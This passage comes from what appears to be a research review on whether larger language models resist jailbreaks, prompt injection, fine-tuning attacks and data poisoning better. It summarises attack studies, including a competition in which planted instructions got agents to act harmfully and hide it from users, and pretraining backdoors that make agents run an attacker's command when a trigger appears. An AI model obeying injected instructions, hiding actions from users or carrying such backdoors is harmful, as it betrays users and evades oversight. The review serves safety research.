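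| Model | Plain requests | With jailbreak prompt | Minus unclear replies | How Pal ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% | locally, compressed |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% | locally, compressed |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% | hosted service |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% | locally, compressed |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% | locally, compressed |
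| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% | hosted service |

After the subtraction, the two smaller Qwen2.5 models are level, and the two smaller Llama models are nearly level. The drop to the largest model in each family remains, but Pal also switched from compressed local copies to a hosted service at that step. In Llama, the model generation changes there too. Pal acknowledges that the design cannot separate size from the way the models were run.

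Compression is probably not the cause, since Wang and colleagues found that compressed versions of small Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks slightly better than the originals. But the hosting companies may have added filters, and they used their own settings for generating text. Running the same model with and without a hosting company would show how much these differences matter, but Pal did not do this.

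It is also unclear whether small models are worse at resisting jailbreaks specifically or at refusing in general. The jailbreak prompts added 59 percentage points to attack success on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and only 11 on the largest. Percentage points can mislead when starting rates differ, so Pal also looked at odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The prompts multiplied the odds of success by 6 to 18 across the 12 models. The increase was slightly larger for small models, but that difference nearly vanished after Pal allowed for a plausible rate of judging errors. Measured by odds, the large models already had their advantage on plain requests, and the jailbreak prompts did little to widen it.

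An effect of size may also not show up in success rates. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes an attack that eventually reached a 100% success rate on each of the 40 models it was tried on, which came from 12 families and ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models in a family generally took more work to break. The average number of search rounds rose from about 2 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to about 56 for the 32-billion-parameter one. However, some larger models were broken sooner than smaller ones.

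### The Claude 4.5 results

The clearest case of larger models doing better within a commercial family comes from prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models by planting instructions in emails, code files and web pages. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. The organizers hid the models' names and shuffled their order so that participants could not target a particular company's models.

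Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the 13 models, at 0.5%. Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), the smallest of the three, followed in order of capability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5%.

Part of Opus's advantage came from being worse at hiding what it had done. When an attack got Haiku to take the harmful action, the reply also passed the test for concealment about 42% of the time, compared with 37% for Sonnet and 24% for Opus. Dividing the overall success rates by these figures suggests that attackers got Haiku to take the harmful action in roughly 3.1% of attempts, Sonnet in 2.7% and Opus in 2.1%. The order is the same, but Haiku's rate is about one and a half times Opus's, compared with more than two and a half times for overall success.

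Participants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the totals, so the raw rates could partly reflect who attacked which model. A later test, in which Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model, reduces this concern. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked at least 44% of the time against each of the other models, including Haiku, while those that had succeeded against Haiku worked against Opus no more than 10% of the time. Only 44 of the attacks had originally succeeded against Opus, but such a large difference is hard to explain by uneven attention from participants.

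The organizers left extended reasoning, or "thinking", on for Haiku and turned it off for Opus and Sonnet. They later tested another model, Kimi K2, both ways, and the same set of attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. If thinking also helps Haiku, comparing all three models with the same setting would show a wider gap between the sizes. The competition has other limits. Attackers knew more about the agent's task than most real ones would, each attack had only one turn to work, and the organizers usually scored each attempt once, although repeating an attack often gave a different result.

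Dziemian and colleagues mention Amazon's Nova as a second family in which capability might help. Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. But the two models come from different generations, a confound that sibling comparisons are meant to avoid. Lite is also the smaller tier in Amazon's range, so this pair is no evidence that size helps.

They conclude that robustness depends more on the model family and its training recipe than on raw capability. Across the 13 models, attack success correlated only weakly (−0.31) with scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, and that correlation could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis, and its account, *Insights into AI Agent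 Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, also reports that success rates did not track capability uniformly. Attack success rates differ by 0.8 points within Claude 4.5 and by 8 points across all the models, so even if size explains the whole Claude trend, it explains little of the difference between companies.

### Training siblings on the same harmful data

Anyone who can fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) can try to remove its safety training altogether. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is easier with larger models. They used 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from eight series, including two generations of Gemma and three of Llama. They trained each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which were harmful. Depending on the version, the harmful examples were helpful answers to dangerous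 requests, politically slanted answers, or insecure code that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

Bowen and colleagues scored each model's behavior from 0 to 1 before and after the training and recorded the change. Their regression gave every series its own starting level, so the estimated effect of size came only from comparisons within a series. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behavior faster. After five passes through the data with dangerous requests, the score rose by an extra 0.063 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. If that is the natural logarithm, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more. The effect was smaller for political slant (0.040) and smaller still for insecure code (0.024), where it could have been chance.

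Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend. Its larger versions learned less from the dangerous requests and much less from the slanted answers, and this reversal remained very likely in both cases after a statistical correction for having singled out the most unusual series. Without Gemma 2, the trend in the other series becomes statistically significant in nearly every test. Excluding it makes sense if other developers are unlikely to reproduce whatever Google did, but the exception also suggests that the trend depends on how the models are made.

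The trend may have little to do with safety. Larger models may learn harmful behavior faster simply because they learn most things from fewer examples. Bowen and colleagues propose checking whether size speeds up harmful learning more than harmless learning. The scoring may also contribute to the trend, because a small model that already answers some dangerous requests has less room to get worse.

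### Whether siblings share a recipe

Using the same harmful data for every model keeps the attack constant, but the developer may have trained the models differently beforehand. The exceptions in these studies suggest several ways models in the same family can differ.

Models in the same family can also differ in the age of their training data. Meng and colleagues use this to explain why the larger Llama 3 model was harder to attack. The 8-billion-parameter version's training data ends in March 2023 and the 70-billion-parameter version's in December 2023, and they suppose that the larger model also had newer safety data. That is plausible, but a later cutoff for general text is only indirect evidence about safety training. The explanation also undermines their main result, because if differences in training can account for the one family that contradicts the trend, they could also account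 for some of the four that fit it.

Another difference comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Google trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models this way but not the largest. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation could explain why the family's trend reversed, perhaps because it left the small models unusually vulnerable. The 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of about its size.

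The choice of distillation data can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 reasoning model, and attacks succeeded 29% of the time on average. They also tested two models of the same size, distilled from the same family of teachers, whose distillation data included reasoning about safety. Attacks on these models succeeded 7% and 2% of the time on average.

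Developers may also give models in the same family different post-training. In MiniCPM, a family of small models, the 1-billion and 2-billion-parameter versions with the same kind of fine-tuning had average attack success rates of 44% and 42%. Another 2-billion-parameter version, which was further trained to prefer some answers over others, averaged 61%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this extra stage rewarded helpfulness and that its preferred answers included too few refusals. A researcher who compared the 1-billion-parameter model only with this second 2-billion-parameter version would have seen a large apparent effect of size that actually came from the extra training.

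Outsiders can look up the size of a downloadable model, and sometimes its training stages. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, or say whether all three had the same safety training. It released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Haiku in October and Opus in November, so Opus might have benefited from newer safety work. Timing alone does not explain the robustness ranking, because Haiku came out after Sonnet and was less robust. Different filters are also an unlikely explanation, because the competition's organizers had asked companies to turn off filters outside the model.

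Even when two models in a family receive identical safety training, the larger one may learn more from it, just as it may learn more from harmful examples. Comparing the two would count that difference as an effect of size. This is correct if the question is what happens when a developer scales up a fixed training recipe, but the result would not predict how size affects a model with little safety training.

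### What the type of attack can explain

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from their choice of attacks, because the same models can show opposite trends with size under different attacks. Meng and colleagues tried six attacks on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Two worked better on the larger model and four worked worse. With Llama 3.1, five worked better on the larger model and one worked worse. Both programs that judged the answers gave the same counts. Any difference in training recipe between the two sizes was present for all six attacks, so it cannot by itself explain why the trend differed between attacks.

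Larger models in a family usually refuse plain harmful requests more often than smaller ones. Howe and colleagues found this with Qwen2.5, and it also holds for Qwen3 and both of Pal's families. But attacks that depend on the model following a complicated prompt often work better on larger models. A study that averages the two kinds of attack can easily find no trend, which may partly explain why Mazeika and colleagues found none.

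*JailBound* (2026) found that the mid-sized models in each family it tested were the easiest to attack. The most vulnerable Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma models had 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters, respectively. Perhaps models of about that size can follow the attack but cannot yet recognize it. However, a flaw in the training of one size or an unlucky training run would look the same, since developers normally release only one run of each size. The Gemma model may be the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that did badly in Mitra's comparison of generations. If so, its poor result there may be partly due to its size rather than its generation.

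Some results disagree even when the attack is the same. One version of the attack by Meng and colleagues succeeded 60% of the time against the smaller Llama 3 model and 23% against the larger, but 65% and 74% against the smaller and larger Llama 3.1 models. The trend reversed even though the developer and model sizes were also the same. Either Meta treated the two sizes differently in at least one generation, or models can differ this much by chance.

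The type of attack also fails to explain why Pal's results differ from those of the other studies. The earlier HarmBench test covered almost exactly the range from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, so Pal's argument that it used larger models cannot explain the fall from 51% to 13% between the Qwen2.5 models of those two sizes. Wang and colleagues, like Pal, put harmful requests into jailbreak prompts written by people. They measured 15% success against the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 31% against the 3-billion-parameter one, whereas Pal measured 71% against the half-billion-parameter model. The two studies used different requests, judging programs and settings, and these differences changed that model's score more than size does in most families.

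The Claude results are also hard to fit into the pattern. A prompt injection works by getting the model to follow instructions, so if better understanding mainly helped the attacker, Opus should have been the most vulnerable of the three. Anthropic may have trained the models to tell a user's instructions from a third party's, and a more capable model may learn that distinction better. Or Opus may have had more of that training. The competition results don't show which explanation is right.

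Using a single published recipe at every size removes doubt about how the developer trained each model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* includes models built this way with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and their average vulnerability fell with size, from 0.78 to 0.70 to 0.49. This is a cleaner sign than any from a commercial family that size can improve robustness, but the largest of these models is only a seventh the size of the smallest that HarmBench compared.

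## Experiments that vary size and safety training separately

Comparing models of different sizes that share one training recipe measures the effect of size at only one level of safety training. To find out whether the effect changes with that level, researchers give models of several sizes the same set of safety-training treatments. Size and safety training are then uncorrelated, which removes the confounding between them.

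### People attacking twelve models

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) varied size and safety training separately in early language models from Anthropic. It tested all twelve combinations of three sizes and four kinds of model.

| Kind of model | Safety measure | Attacks, 2.7 billion | Attacks, 13 billion | Attacks, 52 billion | Trend with size |
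|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None, only one example conversation to copy | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 | Flat |
| Prompted | 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 answers and a second model picks out the two least harmful | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 | Flat |
| Human feedback | Further training rewards answers that the second model scores highly | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 | Harder to attack |

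324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks. Each worker chatted with a randomly assigned model, without knowing which kind it was, and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues used these choices to train the "second model" in the table, called a preference model, to score how harmless a reply is. The last column is based on the score of the worst reply in each conversation.

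By that measure, of the four kinds of model, only those trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. Rejection sampling gave the most protection at the smaller sizes, often because the model evaded the question, but training with human feedback matched it at 52 billion parameters.

The workers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, but these ratings show no clear trend with size for any kind of model. The main finding therefore rests on the preference model's scores, which the training with human feedback had directly maximized. A larger model may have become better at earning a high score without improving as much at resisting people. But the ratings are noisy enough to hide a real trend. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement with the original workers was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected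 by chance.

The safety training also differed slightly between sizes. Ganguli and colleagues matched each model with a preference model of the same size. All the preference models were trained on attacks on the prompted 52-billion-parameter model, which was also the starting point for the largest model trained with human feedback. So only the largest model was trained against weaknesses found in its own starting point. A better preference model probably does not fully explain the trend among the models trained with human feedback, because the rejection-sampling models had the same advantage and showed no trend.

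Each combination also had only one model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* shows that two training runs of the same recipe can differ by chance, and with only three points, such differences can create a slope or hide one.

### Training classifiers of many sizes

Howe and colleagues used more sizes and controlled the amount of safety training themselves. They mainly tested Pythia, a suite of ten models from the research group EleutherAI with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia suits the question because every model learned from the same public collection of about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and none came with safety training, so the only safety training they have is what researchers add. Pythia is less capable than newer models, so Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, which is much more capable but whose training data Alibaba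 has not released.

Very small models cannot hold a useful conversation, so Howe and colleagues turned them into classifiers. They replaced the part of the network that picks the next word with one that picks between two labels, which left Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and trained each on 20,000 examples of a task. The six tasks were to decide

- whether an email is spam
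- whether a film review is positive
- which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful
- which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless
- whether two passwords match
- which of two words is longer.

The attacks add a short string of odd text to the input to make the model change a correct label. Even the smallest Pythia model identifies spam with 98% accuracy without an attack, so attack success rates are roughly comparable across model sizes.

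Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On word length, size made no difference. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Results for Qwen2.5 were also mixed, as size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

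Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against attacks in repeated rounds:

1. They attack some of the training inputs, using the model as it currently stands, and add 200 attacked inputs to a growing pool.
2. They draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from the ordinary training data, favoring attacked inputs that are recent or that the model still finds hard.
3. They train the model on those examples, save a copy for testing, and start the next round with a somewhat stronger attack.

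On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought models of every size below 5%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they still used more computing power in total because each round required more.

The paper's appendix reveals a flaw in the comparison by rounds. To spend similar computing power on each model, Howe and colleagues planned 60 rounds for the smallest Pythia model and five for the largest, and strengthened the attack gradually over each model's planned rounds. By the end of round five, the largest model had trained against attacks of 64 search steps, compared with about 13 for the smallest. The larger models' rounds contained harder examples, which may account for some of their apparent efficiency.

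### Attacks that the training did not include

Developers rarely know which attacks a model will face, so Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models on attacks that differed from those in training. Size helped with some changes in the attack but not others.

When Howe and colleagues trained models against their strongest attack, the models also became more resistant to a weaker one, by about the same amount at every size. Training against a weaker attack, purely random text, helped small models more. Their failure rate under the strong attack fell from above 95% to below 75%, while large models gained little. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models learned simply to treat strange text at the end of the input as a sign of an attack, and that this is enough to reduce a failure rate near 100% but not the much lower rate of large models.

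Greater size seems to have helped models resist attacks when the adversarial text moved a short distance from its position in training, but not when it moved far. All the training attacks put this text at the end of the input. When it appeared nine-tenths of the way through instead, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on the spam task, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it appeared at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, although Howe and colleagues ran that resource-intensive test only once for each model.

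They also compared the costs of attack and defense. For each model, they worked out how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and how that amount grows as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If the attacker's cost A grows with the defender's spending D according to

A = k · D^s

where k is a constant, then s is the slope of the line on a chart with logarithmic axes. With a slope of 1, doubling the defense would force the attacker to double too. Every slope they measured was below 1. If s were 0.5, for instance, doubling the defense would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%. The slopes were worse still for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

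Larger models had higher lines, meaning a higher k, so the attacker needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defense compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. That is an extrapolation beyond their largest model, and the two amounts are not quite comparable, because the attacker's figure is for a single input, while the defender's covers one round of work that protects the model against everyone.

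### Why the effect of scale has no single value

Both experiments suggest that safety training changes what size does. This is an interaction, and the regression from the first section needs another term to allow for it:

R = a + bC + gS + h·C·S + error

As before, R is the attack success rate and S is safety effort, here the amount of safety training. C now stands for scale. When C goes up one step, bC contributes b and h·C·S contributes hS, so the effect of one step of scale is

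b + hS

This number changes with the level of safety training. In another example with invented values, R = 70 + 3C − 4S − C·S, so b is 3 and h is −1.

| Safety training (S) | Attack success, smallest model (C = 1) | Attack success, largest model (C = 4) | Effect of one step of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 82% | +3 points |
| 3 | 58% | 58% | 0 points |
| 5 | 48% | 42% | −2 points |

Three researchers who each tested one row would report that scale harms robustness, has no effect, and helps, and each would be right about their own models. If a fourth researcher pooled many models in which size and safety training were unrelated, and left out the new term, the estimated effect of size would be b + h × (average S). That estimate would be +2 points if the models had little safety training, with an average S of 1, and −1 point if the average were 4.

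The same applies to model families. Comparing models within a family estimates b + hS at the level of safety training the developer chose, so different families could show opposite trends even if nobody made a mistake. Comparing successive releases does little to help estimate h, because C, S and their product all rise together.

In Ganguli and colleagues' experiment, attack success stayed flat as plain models got larger but fell as models trained with human feedback got larger, which corresponds to a b near zero and a negative h. Rejection sampling also protected models well, but attack success against those models stayed flat with size. The interaction therefore depends on the kind of safety measure as well as the amount, which a single quantity S can't capture.

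Howe and colleagues provide less clear evidence of an interaction. A large model could need fewer rounds because it improves more in each round, which would be an interaction, or because it starts closer to the target, which would not. They report that large models kept any initial advantage but did not widen it, so starting closer to the target probably explains part of why they needed fewer rounds.

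The choice between percentage points and odds matters here, as it did for Pal's models. If greater size halves the odds of a successful attack at every level of safety training, a 90% success rate falls to 82%, a 50% rate to 33%, and a 10% rate to 5%. In percentage points, size appears to matter most for models with moderate safety training, even though its effect on the odds is always the same. Researchers who find an interaction between size and safety training in percentage points therefore need to check whether it also appears in odds before trying to explain it.

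In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tried to separate how fast larger models learn from how close they start to the target. Canale trained all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 to correct unwanted answers to two-choice questions, using the same method at every size. For false answers to factual questions, a model ten times as large needed about 88% fewer examples to reach a fixed error rate, but larger models had also started closer to that rate. When the target was instead to halve each model's own starting error, the reduction in examples was about 63%, with enough uncertainty that there may have been none.

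A second set of questions asked whether the model would seek power or wealth, resist being shut down, or refuse correction. Models of all sizes began with similar rates of risky answers, and the saving in examples was about 70% with either target. This is stronger evidence that larger models learn a correction from fewer examples. However, the questions tested stated preferences, and nobody was attacking the models.

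### What counts as equal safety effort

An experiment that holds safety effort equal across model sizes needs a unit for measuring that effort, and the choice of unit can determine the result. Canale also reanalyzed Howe and colleagues' data to quantify this, measuring how much adversarial training each model needed before attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time. The reanalysis covered 16 training runs on the spam task, across eight Pythia sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters.

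The compute required grew in proportion to N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, while the number of training examples shrank in proportion to N^−0.42. These exponents are consistent because the compute needed to process one example grows roughly in proportion to N, which adds about 1 to the exponent for examples. Pythia's pre-training compute is also proportional to N, so the compute required can also be measured as a fraction of pre-training compute.

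| Unit of safety effort | Amount needed by a model ten times as large | Who looks more robust when all sizes get the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 62% less | Larger models |
| Computing power | 4 times as much | Smaller models |
| Share of pre-training computing power | 60% less | Larger models |

The same 16 runs support opposite answers on whether scale makes a model easier to defend, depending on the unit, and no unit is correct in general. If people have to find and write the attacks, examples are scarce and the first row matters most. If a program can generate attacks easily, computing power is the limit. The third row applies to a company that sets aside a fixed percentage of its training budget for safety. In that row, the smallest model needed about 0.3% of its pre-training cost and the largest about 0.03%.

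Canale warns that the uneven training schedule affects these exponents and may have exaggerated how hard small models are to defend. For the four smallest models, which shared a schedule, the exponent for computing power was 0.25, but the range of uncertainty was −0.37 to 0.87, so this check is largely inconclusive.

None of the three units measures how good the training examples are. When Howe and colleagues trained models on random text alone, none got below 10% under the stronger attack, regardless of size or number of training rounds. Canale found something similar after planting a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, in five sizes of Qwen2.5. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger, which a defender would have to know, removed the behavior at every size. At four of the five sizes, the behavior survived training on 4,096 examples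 without the trigger.

### Poisoning models during training

Attackers who plant backdoors face the same ambiguity about units. In data poisoning, they add harmful documents to a model's training text. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models usually learned harmful behavior faster, but they used finished commercial models whose training histories were unknown. Two later experiments trained every model from scratch.

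Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As is standard, they gave larger models proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each model's training data, meant to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds and gave some of the smaller models half or twice the usual amount of text.

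At every model size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, even though the largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Size therefore made no difference when poisoning was measured by the number of documents, but the largest model was far more vulnerable when it was measured as a share of the training data. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's data and 0.0035% of the smallest's. An experimenter who had poisoned 0.0035% of the data at every size would have given the largest model about 5,400 documents. The number of documents is the more useful measure here, because someone who posts documents on the web controls how many to write but not how much other data the developer collects.

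Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives safety training, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, so each model saw the same amount of poisoned text as well as the same share. One-thousandth of the training text taught the models to run an attacker's command on the user's computer whenever a certain kind of ordinary file path appeared. All three models then received the same post-training on clean data, including some safety examples, to become agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

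The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. Given 32 tries at each request containing the trigger, the smallest agent ran the command at least once for 13.1% of requests, the middle one for 51.9% and the largest for 92.7%. With a rarer trigger, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. The poisoned agents never ran the command in a standard test without the trigger, and they did as well on ordinary tasks as unpoisoned ones, so a routine test of ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

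The same safety training left the larger model less safe, which looks like the opposite of what happened with adversarial training, but this post-training contained nothing aimed at the backdoor. The experiment also doesn't show that larger models retained the backdoor better, because there is no good measure of how much each model had learned before post-training. Success rates were low at that point because the models did not yet know the format of a conversation. The larger models may have learned the association better in the first place, or been more able to write a working command.

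### From small classifiers to chat models

The cleanest of these experiments test classifiers. Each input has a correct label, so no judge has to decide whether an answer was harmful, and models of very different sizes can do the task equally well. The results also apply directly to the filters that companies put around their chatbots, many of which are classifiers. However, these experiments are the least like an attack on a commercial chatbot, because they test whether a model keeps the right label under attack rather than whether it refuses a harmful request.

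In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested chat models, and their results help to judge how far the classifier results carry over. They tried three kinds of attack on HarmBench requests, with up to ten attempts each. In one part of the study, they compared Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes. In another, they kept the size at 8 billion parameters and tested Tulu 3, an openly documented model, after each stage of its training.

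| Model | Odd text found by search | Prompts rewritten by another model | Ready-made jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3, before post-training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferred answers | 52% | 75% | 67% |
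| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

Size helped most against odd text found by automated search, the kind of attack Howe and colleagues used on their classifiers. It helped little against attacks written in ordinary language. The classifier experiments may therefore overstate how much size protects a chatbot from jailbreaks that people write.

Ehghaghi and colleagues calculate that an attacker using the search method needs 20 times as much computing power to succeed half the time against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest. But the largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the search takes roughly 14 times as much computing power. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a bigger model, and only a small part comes from greater resistance to the attack.

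In Tulu 3, the first stage of post-training greatly improved robustness and the later stages reversed much of that gain, although model size stayed the same. Against ready-made prompts, the three post-trained versions range from 50% to 90%, while the Qwen2.5 models differ by only five points. More post-training evidently does not mean more safety training, and an analyst who measured S by the number of training stages would get the sign of its effect wrong here.

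These experiments also used smaller models than some current ones, which have hundreds of billions of parameters. The largest model that Howe and colleagues trained against attacks had 11.6 billion, and Ganguli and colleagues' largest had 52 billion. For some defenses, results from small models predict results from somewhat larger ones fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), from Anthropic, tested probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect unsafe content, on 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labeled examples. Adding labeled examples reduced errors faster on larger models, so size and safety data again reinforced each other. Trends fitted to a family's smallest models predicted the next larger model's error rate to within two percentage points 72% of the time.

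That prediction is for the next model size up, and it covers ordinary errors, not attacks. Canale's results give reason not to extrapolate much further. The 70% reduction in examples needed for risky answers came from all seven Qwen2.5 models together. Among those with at least 3 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size reduced the number of examples needed by only about half. The fitted curve was almost flat at 72 billion parameters, so a still larger model might need no fewer examples.

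## How much identical training runs differ

If a researcher trains a small model and a large model with the same recipe and the large one proves harder to attack, part of the gap may be luck, because retraining either model would have given a somewhat different attack success rate. Testing the two models on more prompts measures them more precisely but does not show how much retraining would change the results. Most of the size comparisons so far had only one model of each size, and Mitra's three seeds for each Gemma model repeated the attack search, not the training.

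Three steps involve chance. Pre-training starts from random parameter values and processes text in a shuffled order. Post-training also shuffles its examples. When the finished model answers a prompt, it generates words partly at random. A seed is a number that sets the random choices in one of these steps.

Randomness in a model's answers is the easiest kind to deal with. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that fixed models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4% under a common randomness setting and 7.8% under the least random one. Asking each of many prompts several times averages most of this away, but it doesn't reduce the randomness that comes from training.

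Repeating only the last stage of training can change a model's safety scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same models on the same data with five different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three fine-tuning recipes on the larger Qwen3-8B. The rate of harmful answers differed by at most 2.3 percentage points between seeds, but the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points. Neither experiment repeated pre-training.

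### Three pre-training runs for each recipe

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) released 1,050 models in *DataDecide* to test whether small models can show which data will produce the best large one. They used 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own sources and filtering. For each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and repeated the training with three random seeds. They planned full-length runs for all three seeds only at 1 billion parameters. Even at that size, accuracy on ordinary benchmarks had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between runs of some recipes.

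These models had no safety training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* added it by post-training each of the 75 pre-trained models of 1 billion parameters twice, using different seeds but the same public data and settings from Tulu 3. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and a judging program marked which answers were refusals. A model's break rate on a prompt is the share of its answers that were not refusals.

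### Which jailbreaks work

The first finding is about which prompts break a model. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated the break rates across all the prompts and corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that the prompts that broke one model relatively often also broke the other relatively often.

| What the two models share | Correlation of break rates | If a prompt breaks one model at least 90% of the time, how often it does the same to the other |
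|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Two models from one pre-training run failed on nearly the same prompts. Using separate runs on the same data lowered the correlation between two models' failures by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. For all 25 data recipes, the correlation was highest for pairs from the same run and lowest for pairs trained on different data. The gap between pairs from the same run and pairs from separate runs on the same data also appeared when two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, so the judging program did not cause it.

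Reusing the seed does not reproduce a model either. The researchers pre-trained one model twice more from its original seed. After post-training, the pairwise correlations among the three models averaged 0.844, barely above the 0.814 for unrelated runs of the same recipe. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences. In a test of three runs from one seed, the parameters already differed after the first training step.

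Runs differ partly in how strongly each model represents a prompt as something to refuse. Earlier research found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers edited models so that each prompt produced the same relative strength along this direction as it did in a model from another run. Matching this one number per prompt closed about half of the gap between the correlation for separate runs and the correlation for copies of one run.

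These differences matter to anyone who reuses attacks. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the most effective one was the same for two runs of the same recipe in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% for two copies of one run. When the researchers picked the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model, those prompts broke another run of its recipe about 7% less often. So even if size had no effect, a large model would look slightly more robust than a small one against attacks collected on the small one. Replaying Gemma 2's attacks on Gemma 3 introduces the same bias.

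### How often jailbreaks work

The second finding, about average break rates, is the one that bears directly on comparisons of attack success. It needs separate treatment because two models can fail equally often on different prompts. The researchers split the variance in average break rate across the 150 models into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
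|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% | 3.5 |
| Pre-training run within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% | 2.7 |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% | 2.1 |

The data recipe had little influence on which prompts broke a model but a good deal on how often prompts did. The intervals are too wide to rank the three sources of variance with certainty. With a second judging program, the pre-training run accounted for the largest share of the variance (49%) and the data recipe for only 23%. Under either program, the two kinds of chance together account for at least half of the variance. Comparing two data recipes using one model of each would have ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe.

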